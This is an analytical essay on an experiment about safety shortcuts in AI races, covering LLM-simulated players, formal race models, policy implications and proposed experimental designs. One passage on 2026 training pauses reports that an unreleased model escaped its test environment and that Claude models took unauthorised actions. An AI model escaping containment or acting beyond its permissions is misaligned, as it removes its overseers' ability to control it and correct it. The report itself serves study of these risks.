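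With the two boldest personas, the order reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and players in last place 50%. The researchers suspect that the composition problem explains this reversal. With GPT-5.4-nano, leaders and trailing players chose Unsafe at similar rates, with or without a persona.

### Uses and limits for research on people

Models can help researchers find unclear rules before they pay participants. When the researchers reworded the 41 comprehension questions, three answers changed between right and wrong. These were about a player's own setback risk, the rival's final result and the winner's setback. It makes sense to check whether people also misread the instructions on these points. The human experiment had similar problems, including the wrong average race length and an ambiguous warning about losing "all your earnings".

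Simulated races can also test the statistical analysis. Claude Opus 5 followed a rule simple enough to see directly, but the classifier's weights wrongly made it look reciprocal. The same error could occur with people whose behaviour depends strongly on the treatment.

Pilot runs with language models can reveal faulty software or an option that is never worth choosing, but not how many people will choose Unsafe. They are also a poor guide to how many participants a study needs, because a model's runs vary too little. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that simulated traders had more similar results than human traders and rarely produced the booms and crashes common in human markets. It advises against using models even to pilot such experiments.

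Language models find it especially hard to reproduce how people's behaviour changes over time and responds to other players, and the race depends on both. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), people contributed less to a common fund as the game went on, while models' contributions stayed level or rose. None of the open models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) consistently matched both how often people cooperate and how they respond to a change of partners.

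*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) points to one reason. Every model missed some of the original results in only one of the paper's attempted replications, that of an experiment that required participants to learn from other people's choices. If the simulated players who move first do not behave like people, later players never see the behaviour they are supposed to react to. The same problem arises when two copies of Claude Opus 5 play the race, because neither ever makes a surprising move for the other to respond to.

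Evidence from similar contests is also missing. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found fifteen studies that compared models with people in strategic games, but none on the standard contests in which every competitor pays for effort and only the winner receives the prize.

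## From paired strangers to companies and states

Each person in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment raced once, against a stranger, for a prize of £2. AI developers have investors, lawyers and safety teams, they have competed with the same few rivals for years, and their mistakes can harm people outside the race. The researchers mention most of these differences as limitations, but they also use their results to advise governments.

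### What changes outside the laboratory

Each participant decided alone, within two minutes. In a company, engineers, executives and a board may all discuss whether to skip a safety test, and they can catch mistakes that one hurried person would miss. But the people who decide may not bear the consequences. A manager at the battery firm could collect a bonus for winning the contract and change jobs before the recall. Employees can also push for caution, as 1,134 from OpenAI and other AI companies did in July 2026 when they joined a call for restraint (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

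Developers know far more about their technology than the participants knew about theirs, but less about the danger. The instructions gave the exact maximum risk, whereas nobody knows how likely an advanced AI system is to cause a disaster. In the climate experiments, cooperation collapsed when people did not know where the danger began, so not knowing the risk may make developers less careful. Developers may learn caution from small accidents, but they cannot learn from a disaster that ends the race.

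A player with more rivals is more likely to see at least one of them choose Unsafe. Players in the experiment chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. If each rival did so independently at that rate, a player with four rivals would see at least one Unsafe move in 97% of rounds, up from 58% with one rival, so someone who copied the least careful of the four would hardly ever choose Safe.

The game leaves out reputation and regulation, which usually favour caution. But reputation can favour speed if investors notice a new product more readily than a skipped test. The prospect of regulation may affect behaviour before any law exists. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the AI industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

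Harm to outsiders changes the incentives in a less obvious way. Suppose that winning is worth *V* if nothing goes wrong, that a disaster has probability *p*, and that it costs each developer it affects *L*. If only the winner can suffer the disaster, as in the experiment, the advantage of winning over losing is:

*(1 − p)V − pL*

A large enough *L* makes losing the better result. If the disaster affects both developers, whoever wins, the loser also expects to lose *pL*, and the advantage of winning is:

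*(1 − p)V*

The harm from the disaster cancels out, so finishing first is better however terrible the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this cancellation central to its account of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The argument assumes that *p* is the same whoever wins. A developer whose own shortcuts raise *p* still has a reason to avoid them, but can no longer escape the danger by coming second.

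These differences push in both directions, so the 58% rate does not show how often companies cut corners. The tendency to react to a rival is more likely to apply to companies, because they too can see some of what their rivals do and can fall behind if they slow down alone.

### The advice to reduce competitive pressure

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, rather than only address individual risk. They acknowledge that their experiment held competition constant, so it did not test what people do when competition is weaker. People might have chosen Unsafe nearly as often without a rival, since it pays more in every round.

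"Competitive pressure" could also refer to the size of the prize, the number of rivals, the gap between them or how much they can observe about each other. A government that wanted to reduce competitive pressure would have to choose which of these to change, but the experiment varied none of them.

The data give some reason to doubt policies that rely on developers' fear of harm to themselves. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on newcomers to the race. The researchers list liability among the measures that future experiments should test. Liability makes an accident more costly for the developer who causes it, so it resembles a higher private risk more than weaker competition. It might still deter developers who currently face almost no penalty, because Unsafe play may have fallen when the maximum risk rose from 10% to 60%.

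The link between a player's choice and the rival's last move gives some support to policies that prevent unsafe moves before anyone can copy them, though less than a randomised comparison would. It does not favour reducing the number of competitors over, for example, inspecting all of them.

Weaker competition also has drawbacks that the game leaves out. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI argues that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, but a policy that left one firm in charge of a powerful technology would need a stronger justification than this experiment.

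### Fewer rivals and credible promises

Formal models can vary the amount of competition, which the experiment did not. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. They found that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once it arrives.

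In their model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, beyond which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. *L* drops out of the formula above for the same reason.

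In the model, limiting computing power, a popular way of slowing the race, could make catastrophe more likely when there are few firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster.

Credible promises can also help. If one firm convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them may be better off. Reciprocal players in the experiment would respond similarly, but participants had no way to make a binding promise. They knew that a rival who chose Safe could choose Unsafe in the next round.

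Real companies face a similar difficulty. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. States have no higher authority to enforce a promise to pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) nevertheless argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

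Firms may sometimes slow down without having promised to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms whose risk of a shared disaster depends on how far the more advanced one has moved beyond a rising safety threshold. In one equilibrium, firms that are level both pause while they are slightly above the threshold but race once they are well above it. Constant racing can also be an equilibrium, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. In this model, self-restraint therefore has to begin early and depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

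### Helping the competitor who is behind

Fernández Domingos and Han's idea of protecting lagging competitors could help or harm, depending on which competitor is behind. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a very hostile state that is behind but still has a chance of winning cuts corners, so the danger falls if it catches up. Any other trailing state waits, so the danger rises if it catches up. Sharing technology with the trailing state could therefore reduce the danger in the first case but increase it in the second.

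Making a technology safer can also increase the danger. Suppose a state uses a weaker version of a weapon, with a 4% chance of disaster, because the more powerful version carries a 20% chance. If researchers halve the powerful version's risk to 10% and the state switches to it, the chance of disaster rises from 4% to 10%. Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*, and find that it stops being a problem once the technology is safe enough.

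The experiment showed little sign of risk compensation on this scale. At the average rates of Unsafe play, a winner's setback risk was about 33% in the 60% treatment and 6.4% in the 10% treatment. If people had played Unsafe only as often in the 10% treatment as in the 60% treatment, the risk would have been 5.6%, so the extra Unsafe play offset less than one percentage point of the improvement. However, the reversal in the model comes from a more powerful option that becomes attractive only when it is safer, and the experiment did not offer one.

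### When transparency helps

The researchers also recommend transparency and monitoring, to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests the opposite, since teams in it take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of a 2024 journal article, asked when that result holds. They introduced a *decisiveness* parameter, *m*, which controls how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In a standard formula of this type:

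*chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))*

A competitor with a lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and nearly 100% if *m* is 100. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

When competitors know each other's capabilities, those who are far apart compete less, while those who are close cut corners to get ahead. Emery and colleagues found that this corner-cutting makes public information more dangerous only in highly decisive races. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, and public information usually makes the race safer than if each competitor knows only its own capability.

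The laboratory race is as decisive as a race can be, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. If AI development is less predictable, the model gives some reason to think openness would do less harm there than in the experiment. But the model concerns fixed capabilities, whereas participants in the experiment saw each other's progress and choices.

Showing players their rivals' moves can increase unsafe behaviour as well as reduce it. For the hypothetical player in the full main regression, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to 65%. Suppose that players who cannot see the rival's move respond in proportion to how likely they think an Unsafe move was. If they believe that rivals choose Unsafe 80% of the time, they will choose it 62% of the time themselves. If the true rate is 40%, showing them the moves lowers their own rate to 56%. If they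 instead believe the rate is 40% when it is actually 80%, showing them the moves raises their own rate from 56% to 62%.

A government would therefore need to know whether developers overestimate or underestimate how often others cut corners. The experiment cannot help with this, because all players saw their rival's last move.

### What players do in simulation games

Simulation games include much that the online race leaves out. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about possible AI futures, over four years. The facilitators repeatedly saw races destabilise the simulated world and came to regard international cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reached agreements, but these were not always robust,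 and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

This supports the concern about racing in a richer setting, where corporate and national interests are hard to align. It is weaker evidence of cause than the online experiment because Gruetzemacher and colleagues report patterns that facilitators noticed, without randomly assigning some groups to a world with less competition. Players who know that a game is about the dangers of an AI race may also act out the story they expect.

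### Anthropic's delay in 2026

A recent decision by a real developer shows how hard it is to separate the explanations outside the laboratory. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that describes the delay as substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

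It is too early to know whether rivals will follow. On the same day, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits to how far AI can surpass people, so that cautious companies are not left behind. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not specify the first limit or who would enforce it. Its statement may not have been a reply to Anthropic, and the first reports mention no matching delay. Verbal support came faster in September, when Berkowitz reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind had endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing within nine hours, but agreeing in public is much easier than stopping a training run.

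The delay may not have set Anthropic back much either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic would have been working on later stages of training at that point in its normal cycle anyway. It is therefore unclear how much ground Anthropic gave up, whereas a Safe choice in the game always gives up half a step.

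Even if the delay was a real sacrifice, it is consistent with every explanation. Anthropic may have been reciprocating a rival's caution. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training in August. OpenAI says another pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

The perceived danger had changed too. OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and Anthropic paused some training after its own models took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Amodei said that no incident prompted the November delay, but the earlier incidents may have changed how the company judged the risk. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry instead attributed the earlier pauses to a public letter on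 pacing that both companies had endorsed.

Race position could also explain the decision. In September, Amodei argued that US companies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader can be more careful when further ahead. Another of StanislavKrym's readers suspected that Chinese companies had recently fallen further back. Alternatively, Anthropic's leaders may be more cautious than others. Amodei has worked on AI risks since 2016, which would fit an explanation based on personal attitudes.

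A leading company may also influence both how safely and how fast its rivals work. Amodei admits that a company leading the "Race to the Top" also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy leads others to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence.

Rivals' pauses, safety incidents, public pressure and possibly the gap with China all changed within a few months. Anthropic was also newly listed on the stock market and faced calls for regulation. There is no otherwise identical company for which only one of these factors changed, so we cannot tell from Anthropic's decision which of them mattered.

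## Design choices that would separate the explanations

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign much of what Fernández Domingos and Han left to their players, such as who is ahead and what the rival has just done. Nobody can rerun Anthropic's decision this way, with the same managers and a different rival. Each of these design changes makes one explanation easier to test, but most also make the experiment more expensive or less like a real race.

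### Assigning positions and rivals

The simplest test of race position is a random head start. Before the first round, a coin flip could put one player a full step ahead in some pairs, while other pairs start level. Leaders and trailing players would then be equally bold on average, so differences in risk preference wouldn't explain a gap between their choices. Their first-round choices also couldn't be a response to the rival's moves. Comparing them with the level pairs would show whether trailing players speed up, leaders slow down, or both. Kassab and Xie assigned positions this way in their patent race.

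A head start can also separate position from money, which rise together in the original race. Researchers could give some players an extra half step and others the 1.8 units that normally come with it, then see which changes their rivals' choices. But these leads come from luck, and people may defend a lead more fiercely when they have earned it.

To test reciprocity, researchers need to control the rival's moves. The rival can be a computer program that opens with Safe or Unsafe at random, as long as participants know they are playing a program, since economics experiments normally rule out deception. A head start for the participant can then offset the ground the program gains by opening with Unsafe. If every participant has to open with Safe, and a program that opens with Unsafe starts half a step behind, the two are level after the first round. If participants still choose Unsafe more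 often after an Unsafe opening than after a Safe one, they are responding to the move and not to falling behind.

People may not punish a programmed rival or treat its moves as a guide to what is normal. One compromise is for the rival's moves to come from recordings of earlier participants, who are paid according to the new result. The rival is then a real person with earnings at stake, but cannot react.

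A third approach is to ask each person what they would do in every possible situation, which economists call the *strategy method*. A race has 20 situations to ask about, because each player has two possible last moves and the gap between them can be one of five sizes. Everyone answers as both leader and trailing player, so researchers can compare the same person's choices in each position, even in situations that rarely arise. Researchers can also use the recorded answers of an absent player to determine how that player would react to a rival's moves.

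Dal Bó and Fréchette warn that people asked for a full strategy may not think in complete plans, and that being asked for one may change how they play. People may also struggle to express what they do, or the available options may not include it. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, however, the strategies people chose agreed well with those a statistical method inferred from their round-by-round choices. The race poses a harder problem, because someone calmly filling in a form may not feel the anxiety of watching a rival pull away. Asking for full strategies could therefore underestimate a fear of falling behind.

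### Removing the rival

None of these changes shows how people would behave without competition. For that, some participants need to play alone. In a solo version, a player could receive 1 unit for each Safe choice, 2.4 for each Unsafe choice and a guaranteed prize of 50 units at the end, with the usual setback risk. Average earnings over nine rounds would be:

| Unsafe choices in nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
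|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 60 | 56 | 54 |
| 9 | 64 | 29 | 7 |

At the 60% and 90% risk levels, a player alone would maximize average earnings by never choosing Unsafe. In the race, a single Unsafe choice against a rival who always plays Safe raises average earnings from 59 units to about 100. If people chose Unsafe nearly as often alone as in the race, competition could not be the main cause of their unsafe choices.

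The solo version removes both the chance of a bigger prize and the other person. Researchers could separate their effects with an intermediate version, in which a marker on the screen advances exactly as a recorded rival did. The player would win 100 units by finishing ahead of the marker. The player would face the same gambles as in the race, but nobody else would gain or lose.

Solo play would be a useful measure of risk preference because it uses the same setback rule as the race. It would show whether people who take risks alone also take them against a rival.

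### Measuring danger, risk preference and beliefs

Running all the treatments at the same time and assigning people to them at random, ideally within each nationality, would isolate the effect of the level of risk. This has few drawbacks, although live players may wait longer for a partner in the same treatment. Using five levels of risk instead of three would help show where behaviour changes, but each level would have fewer people.

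A better measure of risk preference needs more than one lottery. If a single task has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar tasks has a reliability of:

*kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)*

Bagaïni and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.25 for behavioural tasks. At that level, using two tasks would raise reliability to 0.40, four to 0.57 and twelve to 0.80, the conventional standard. Twelve lotteries would take up much of a 20-minute session. Two lotteries and a few questions about willingness to take risks would be a reasonable compromise, since two measurements are enough for the correction Gillen and colleagues proposed.

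Researchers also need to know what players expect their rivals to do. Fernández Domingos and Han asked only after the race, in an open question, whether people had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often. By then, the rival's actual behaviour may have influenced their answers. A better design would ask players before each choice how likely their rival is to choose Unsafe, and pay them for accurate answers. Researchers could then compare players who have the same expectation but different positions in the race. Because the question may make people more strategic, only half the participants should receive it.

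In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe a test that combines asking for beliefs with the strategy method. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o gave its actions and beliefs in both roles of three simple games, with six sets of payoffs for each game. Its choices hardly changed with the payoffs and had little connection with its beliefs. The same pattern in people would suggest that they were following a habit rather than working out the best reply.

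Having participants play against a program whose strategy they know would more clearly distinguish fear of falling behind from calculation. If they know that the program always chooses Unsafe and that the maximum risk is 90%, finishing half a step behind is worth 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 for keeping level. A player who calculates should therefore fall behind on purpose, while one who fears falling behind should refuse to.

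### The rules of the race

If the race had a known ending instead of a random one, researchers could calculate exactly what the last choice is worth, but earlier behaviour might change too. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that in two experiments comparing random and known endings, experienced players trusted or cooperated more when the ending was random. A third found no increase, though contributions to a common fund fell further by the end when people knew which round was last. A known ending also doesn't make people behave as theory predicts. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) found that initial cooperation depends significantly on the details of the game. In theory, players who know which round is last should never cooperate, because defection pays in the last round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the first.

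Luck in the length of randomly ended games can distort comparisons between treatments. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, analysed 103 sessions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which people played several games. When most of the early games were long, cooperation in later games was 44% higher. Everyone in a session usually experiences the same lengths, and the experiments had no more than ten sequences of lengths per treatment, so luck does not reliably average out. In three other published experiments, the measured treatment effect varied with the lengths players had experienced. Researchers can avoid this by drawing several sequences in advance and using the same ones in every treatment.

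The size of the prize relative to the round earnings affects how to interpret an Unsafe choice. If both options paid the same in each round, Unsafe would offer only speed, and a player who had given up on winning would have no reason to choose it. But equal pay would also remove the cost of precautions, which is part of the problem that real developers face. Varying the prize while holding round earnings fixed would directly test one form of competitive pressure.

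Another choice is whether the loser can suffer a setback. Take a player who is a full step behind before the last of nine rounds, has chosen Unsafe four times, holds 12 units and thinks the rival is equally likely to choose either option. This player cannot win or tie. The extra average earnings from choosing Unsafe, in units, are:

| Who can suffer a setback | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
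|---|---|---|---|
| Winners and tied players only | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Everyone | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

If losers were exposed to the danger too, players with no hope of winning would have a reason to respond to its level, and finishing second on purpose would no longer be profitable when the danger is 90%. The drawback is that this design would depart from the original theory, in which a company that loses the race has no dangerous product to release.

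An experiment could also make a setback harm someone else, for instance by destroying part of the rival's earnings or cancelling a donation to charity. To isolate concern for others, the experiment should keep the total loss the same across treatments and change only who bears it. Otherwise, participants might avoid a shared setback because the total loss is larger, not because it harms someone else.

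The labels SAFE and UNSAFE may make people more careful by suggesting which option is responsible, while the promise of "technological supremacy" may encourage them to race. Neutral wording removes both influences, but researchers then learn less about how people behave when they know that safety is at stake. Wording is easy to vary, so researchers could randomize the labels and the story separately to see whether either affects choices.

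### One race or many

People often need practice before their behaviour reflects the incentives. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how much cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would rise if the chance of another round went from about 10% to 90%. The increase was 13 percentage points in people's first game, 39 in their seventh and 61 in their fifteenth. The response to danger in a race could also start weak and grow with practice, and an experiment with only one race per person could not detect that growth.

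If people learned in AI races as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of danger would be best measured in the first move of each new race. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder) assumes that experience and the payoffs affect only the first round of each game, and that later choices depend only on what happened in the previous round. This simple model predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as more complicated ones.

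Players would have to see after each race whether they had suffered a setback, and at low risk they would seldom see one. Someone who chooses Unsafe half the time and wins or ties five races out of ten has a 23% chance of at least one setback when the maximum risk is 10%, and a 95% chance when it is 90%. Treatments would therefore differ in what players experience as well as in the stated risk. Researchers could instead show everyone a large sample of past results, but they would then be studying how players respond to information rather than to personal loss.

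If participants play several races and are paid for every one, those who have already earned a lot might take more risks, so it would be better to pay for one race chosen at random. Paying for one random *round* would not work as well. *Payment schemes in random-termination experimental games* shows that this makes players favour the present, because only the early rounds are certain to happen.

When participants play against live partners, one aggressive player can influence an opponent, who then influences the next one. Participants who mix in this way are not independent, so the analysis has to treat each group of them as a single unit, which greatly reduces the effective sample size.

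### How many people are enough

The *power* of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant result when the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. When a study compares two treatments with *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest effect it can detect with that power is about:

*d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × √(1 + ρ)*

Here *d* is Cohen's *d*, the effect size measure used earlier, and ρ is the correlation between partners' rates of Unsafe play. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The last term adjusts for the second person in a pair adding less information when partners behave alike.

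The preregistered comparison had 105 people at a maximum risk of 60% and 136 at 90%. If partners' choices were unrelated, it could reliably detect only an effect of *d* = 0.36 or more. That is a difference of nearly nine percentage points, because individual rates of Unsafe play had a standard deviation of about 24 points. Fernández Domingos and Han report that the choices of winners and losers in a pair were positively correlated, so the true threshold was higher. The table shows how the correlation affects this threshold and the sample needed to detect a small effect of *d* = 0.2, or about five points.

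| Correlation between partners | Smallest detectable effect with 105 and 136 people | People needed per treatment for *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 394 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 512 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 628 |

A reliable test for a small effect of danger would need about 800 to 1,250 people to compare just two levels of risk. Having participants play against programs or recorded rivals helps, because each participant then counts as an independent observation.

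It is even harder to test whether one circumstance changes the effect of another, such as whether people copy their rivals less when the danger is high. The researcher has to compare two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a difference between them as large as the original effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the original effect.

### Dropout, comprehension and the choice of participants

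When one player leaves a live race, the other player's data are also cut short. Only about 1.4% of players timed out during the race in the original experiment, but if the same share left in each of ten races, about 13% would be gone by the end. A program could take over from a missing player, provided everyone knows in advance that this might happen.

Dropout is most harmful when it differs between treatments, because the people who remain are then no longer comparable. Comprehension tests can create the same problem. In the original experiment, 5% of recruits failed the test in the 10% treatment, 3% in the 60% treatment and 8% in the 90% treatment. The instructions differed only in the maximum risk, so the gap may reflect who signed up. Researchers could teach and test the rules first, using an example level of risk, and assign the real level only to people who pass. Anyone who fails or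 leaves before that point cannot make the treatment groups differ. Even then, a strict test may leave participants who are more patient or better at arithmetic than most people.

The choice of participants may matter less than the choice of design. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) re-analysed large projects that had tested the same claims in many ways. The typical spread in true effects, in units of *d*, was 0.06 between groups of participants and 0.23 between designs. The estimate for designs rests on only two papers. In a 2025 reply to critics, they acknowledged that the estimate for participants may be too low because most of the samples came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Technology managers may also differ from online volunteers in ways that such projects never tested.

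The choice of statistical analysis can matter as much as the design. When several teams tested the same claim on the same data, accounting for the variation in their results typically made the margin of error about four times as wide. On a smaller scale, the race experiment's two regressions disagree about the effect of a player's own last move. Researchers should therefore choose the main analysis before collecting the data.

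### Forty-five designs for one question

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that design matters. Forty-five research teams each designed an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with a version that included competition and one without it. The organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 designs, about 400 to each.

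The teams interpreted the question in very different ways. In one experiment, people reported how many puzzles they had solved. The competitive version paid them a bonus for reporting more than a rival, which gave them a reason to lie. In another, people competed at positioning sliders on a screen and then decided how much money to give to charity. A third awarded symbolic medals for encoding words, then let people raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

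Competition made behaviour slightly less moral on average (*d* = −0.09). Of the 45 designs, seven showed a significant harmful effect at the 5% level, two showed a significant beneficial effect and 36 showed neither. The spread in true effects between designs was 0.17, about twice the size of the average effect. A researcher who had run only one of these experiments could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

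The results of individual designs would also have been hard to predict. Other teams' ratings of a design's quality were not clearly related to its result. Three basic features, including how the design measured morality and whether the competition was for money, explained only about 6% of the variation. Huber and colleagues suggest varying features systematically while keeping everything else the same. A study of races should do this with head starts, rivals and levels of risk.

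Their results also show the limits of a large sample. If experiments on AI races vary as much as theirs did, with a spread of 0.17 between designs, the power formula implies that a single design could not reliably detect an average effect smaller than about 0.47, however many people took part. (Huber and colleagues give a limit of 0.30, but that figure matches the sampling error of a single 400-person study, not the spread between designs.) Splitting 4,000 people evenly across ten designs, instead of putting them all in one, would lower the smallest detectable average effect from about 0.48 to about 0.17.

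The spread may be smaller for races, because "moral behaviour" is broader than choosing Unsafe. Dropout may also have exaggerated the spread. In four of the 45 designs, dropout rates differed between the two versions, and these designs showed more harmful effects than the rest. Even so, a claim about races in general needs evidence from more than one kind of race.

### A factorial experiment

In a *factorial* experiment, researchers vary several features at once and test every combination. The following design would test risk preference, the level of danger, reciprocity and fear of falling behind together, with each person making only one choice.

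Every participant takes over a company before the ninth and last round of a race that two earlier participants played. Both companies have chosen Unsafe four times in eight rounds, so each holds 12 units and has accumulated the same setback risk. The participant's company chose Safe in the eighth round. The result affects how much money the earlier player who ran the rival company earns.

The researchers then randomly assign three features:

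- The maximum risk is 10% or 90%.
- A head start puts the participant's company half a step ahead or half a step behind.
- The rival chose Safe or Unsafe in the eighth round.

The rival's last move has already been recorded. The researchers select the records so that exactly half of these final moves are Unsafe, whatever the rival did in round eight. They tell participants this, so seeing an Unsafe move in round eight gives participants no reason to expect another. Before the race, each participant plays the solo version, chooses among two sets of lotteries and rates their own willingness to take risks.

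The prize should be 20 units instead of 100. With the smaller prize, the average gain from choosing Unsafe is almost the same for a leader and a trailing player:

| Position before the last round | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Half a step behind | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Half a step ahead | 5.7 | 0.4 |

People who maximise their average earnings would therefore not behave differently when behind. A trailing player who chooses Safe is sure of about 13 units, while a leader faces some chance of a setback either way, so a dislike of risk gives the trailing player more reason than the leader to choose Safe. If anything, this would hide the effect of a fear of falling behind.

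The next table shows the percentage of people who would choose Unsafe in each of the eight cells if only one explanation were true. For illustration, it assumes an average of 50% and a change of ten points in either direction. The risk-preference column lists bold people first and cautious people second.

| Maximum risk | Position | Rival's last move | Risk preference | Level of danger | Reciprocity | Fear of falling behind |
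|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Behind | Unsafe | 60 / 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | Behind | Safe | 60 / 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 10% | Ahead | Unsafe | 60 / 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 10% | Ahead | Safe | 60 / 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 90% | Behind | Unsafe | 60 / 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | Behind | Safe | 60 / 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 90% | Ahead | Unsafe | 60 / 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 90% | Ahead | Safe | 60 / 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

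Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If several are true, their effects should add up, and the experiment can estimate each one separately. If leaders chose Unsafe more often than trailing players, that would support the idea that a narrow lead makes people cut corners to defend it. The gap between bold and cautious people should be smallest among leaders at the 10% risk level, because choosing Unsafe adds only about one percentage point to their chance of losing everything.

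A sample of about 800 people, or 100 per cell, could detect a ten-point difference for each of the three assigned features, because every comparison uses the whole sample. Correcting for three tests would raise the number to about 1,050. The rivals would come from recorded nine-round races, so the experiment would need no live pairs, but it would first need enough of those recordings.

The main drawback is that the design is less realistic. Someone who takes over a company for one round may care less about its position than someone who has watched a lead disappear. The design also removes one reason to copy a rival, the expectation that the rival will repeat its last move, and this reason may be important in longer races.

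A second group of participants, who do not know how often the final moves are Unsafe, would have that reason again. At a maximum risk of 10%, a leader gains 1.0 unit from choosing Unsafe if the rival chooses Safe and 10.5 if the rival chooses Unsafe. A trailing player gains 10.0 if the rival chooses Safe and 1.4 if the rival chooses Unsafe. If people expect rivals to repeat their last move and choose the best reply, leaders should copy the rival and trailing players should do the opposite. If people are retaliating, both should copy the rival.
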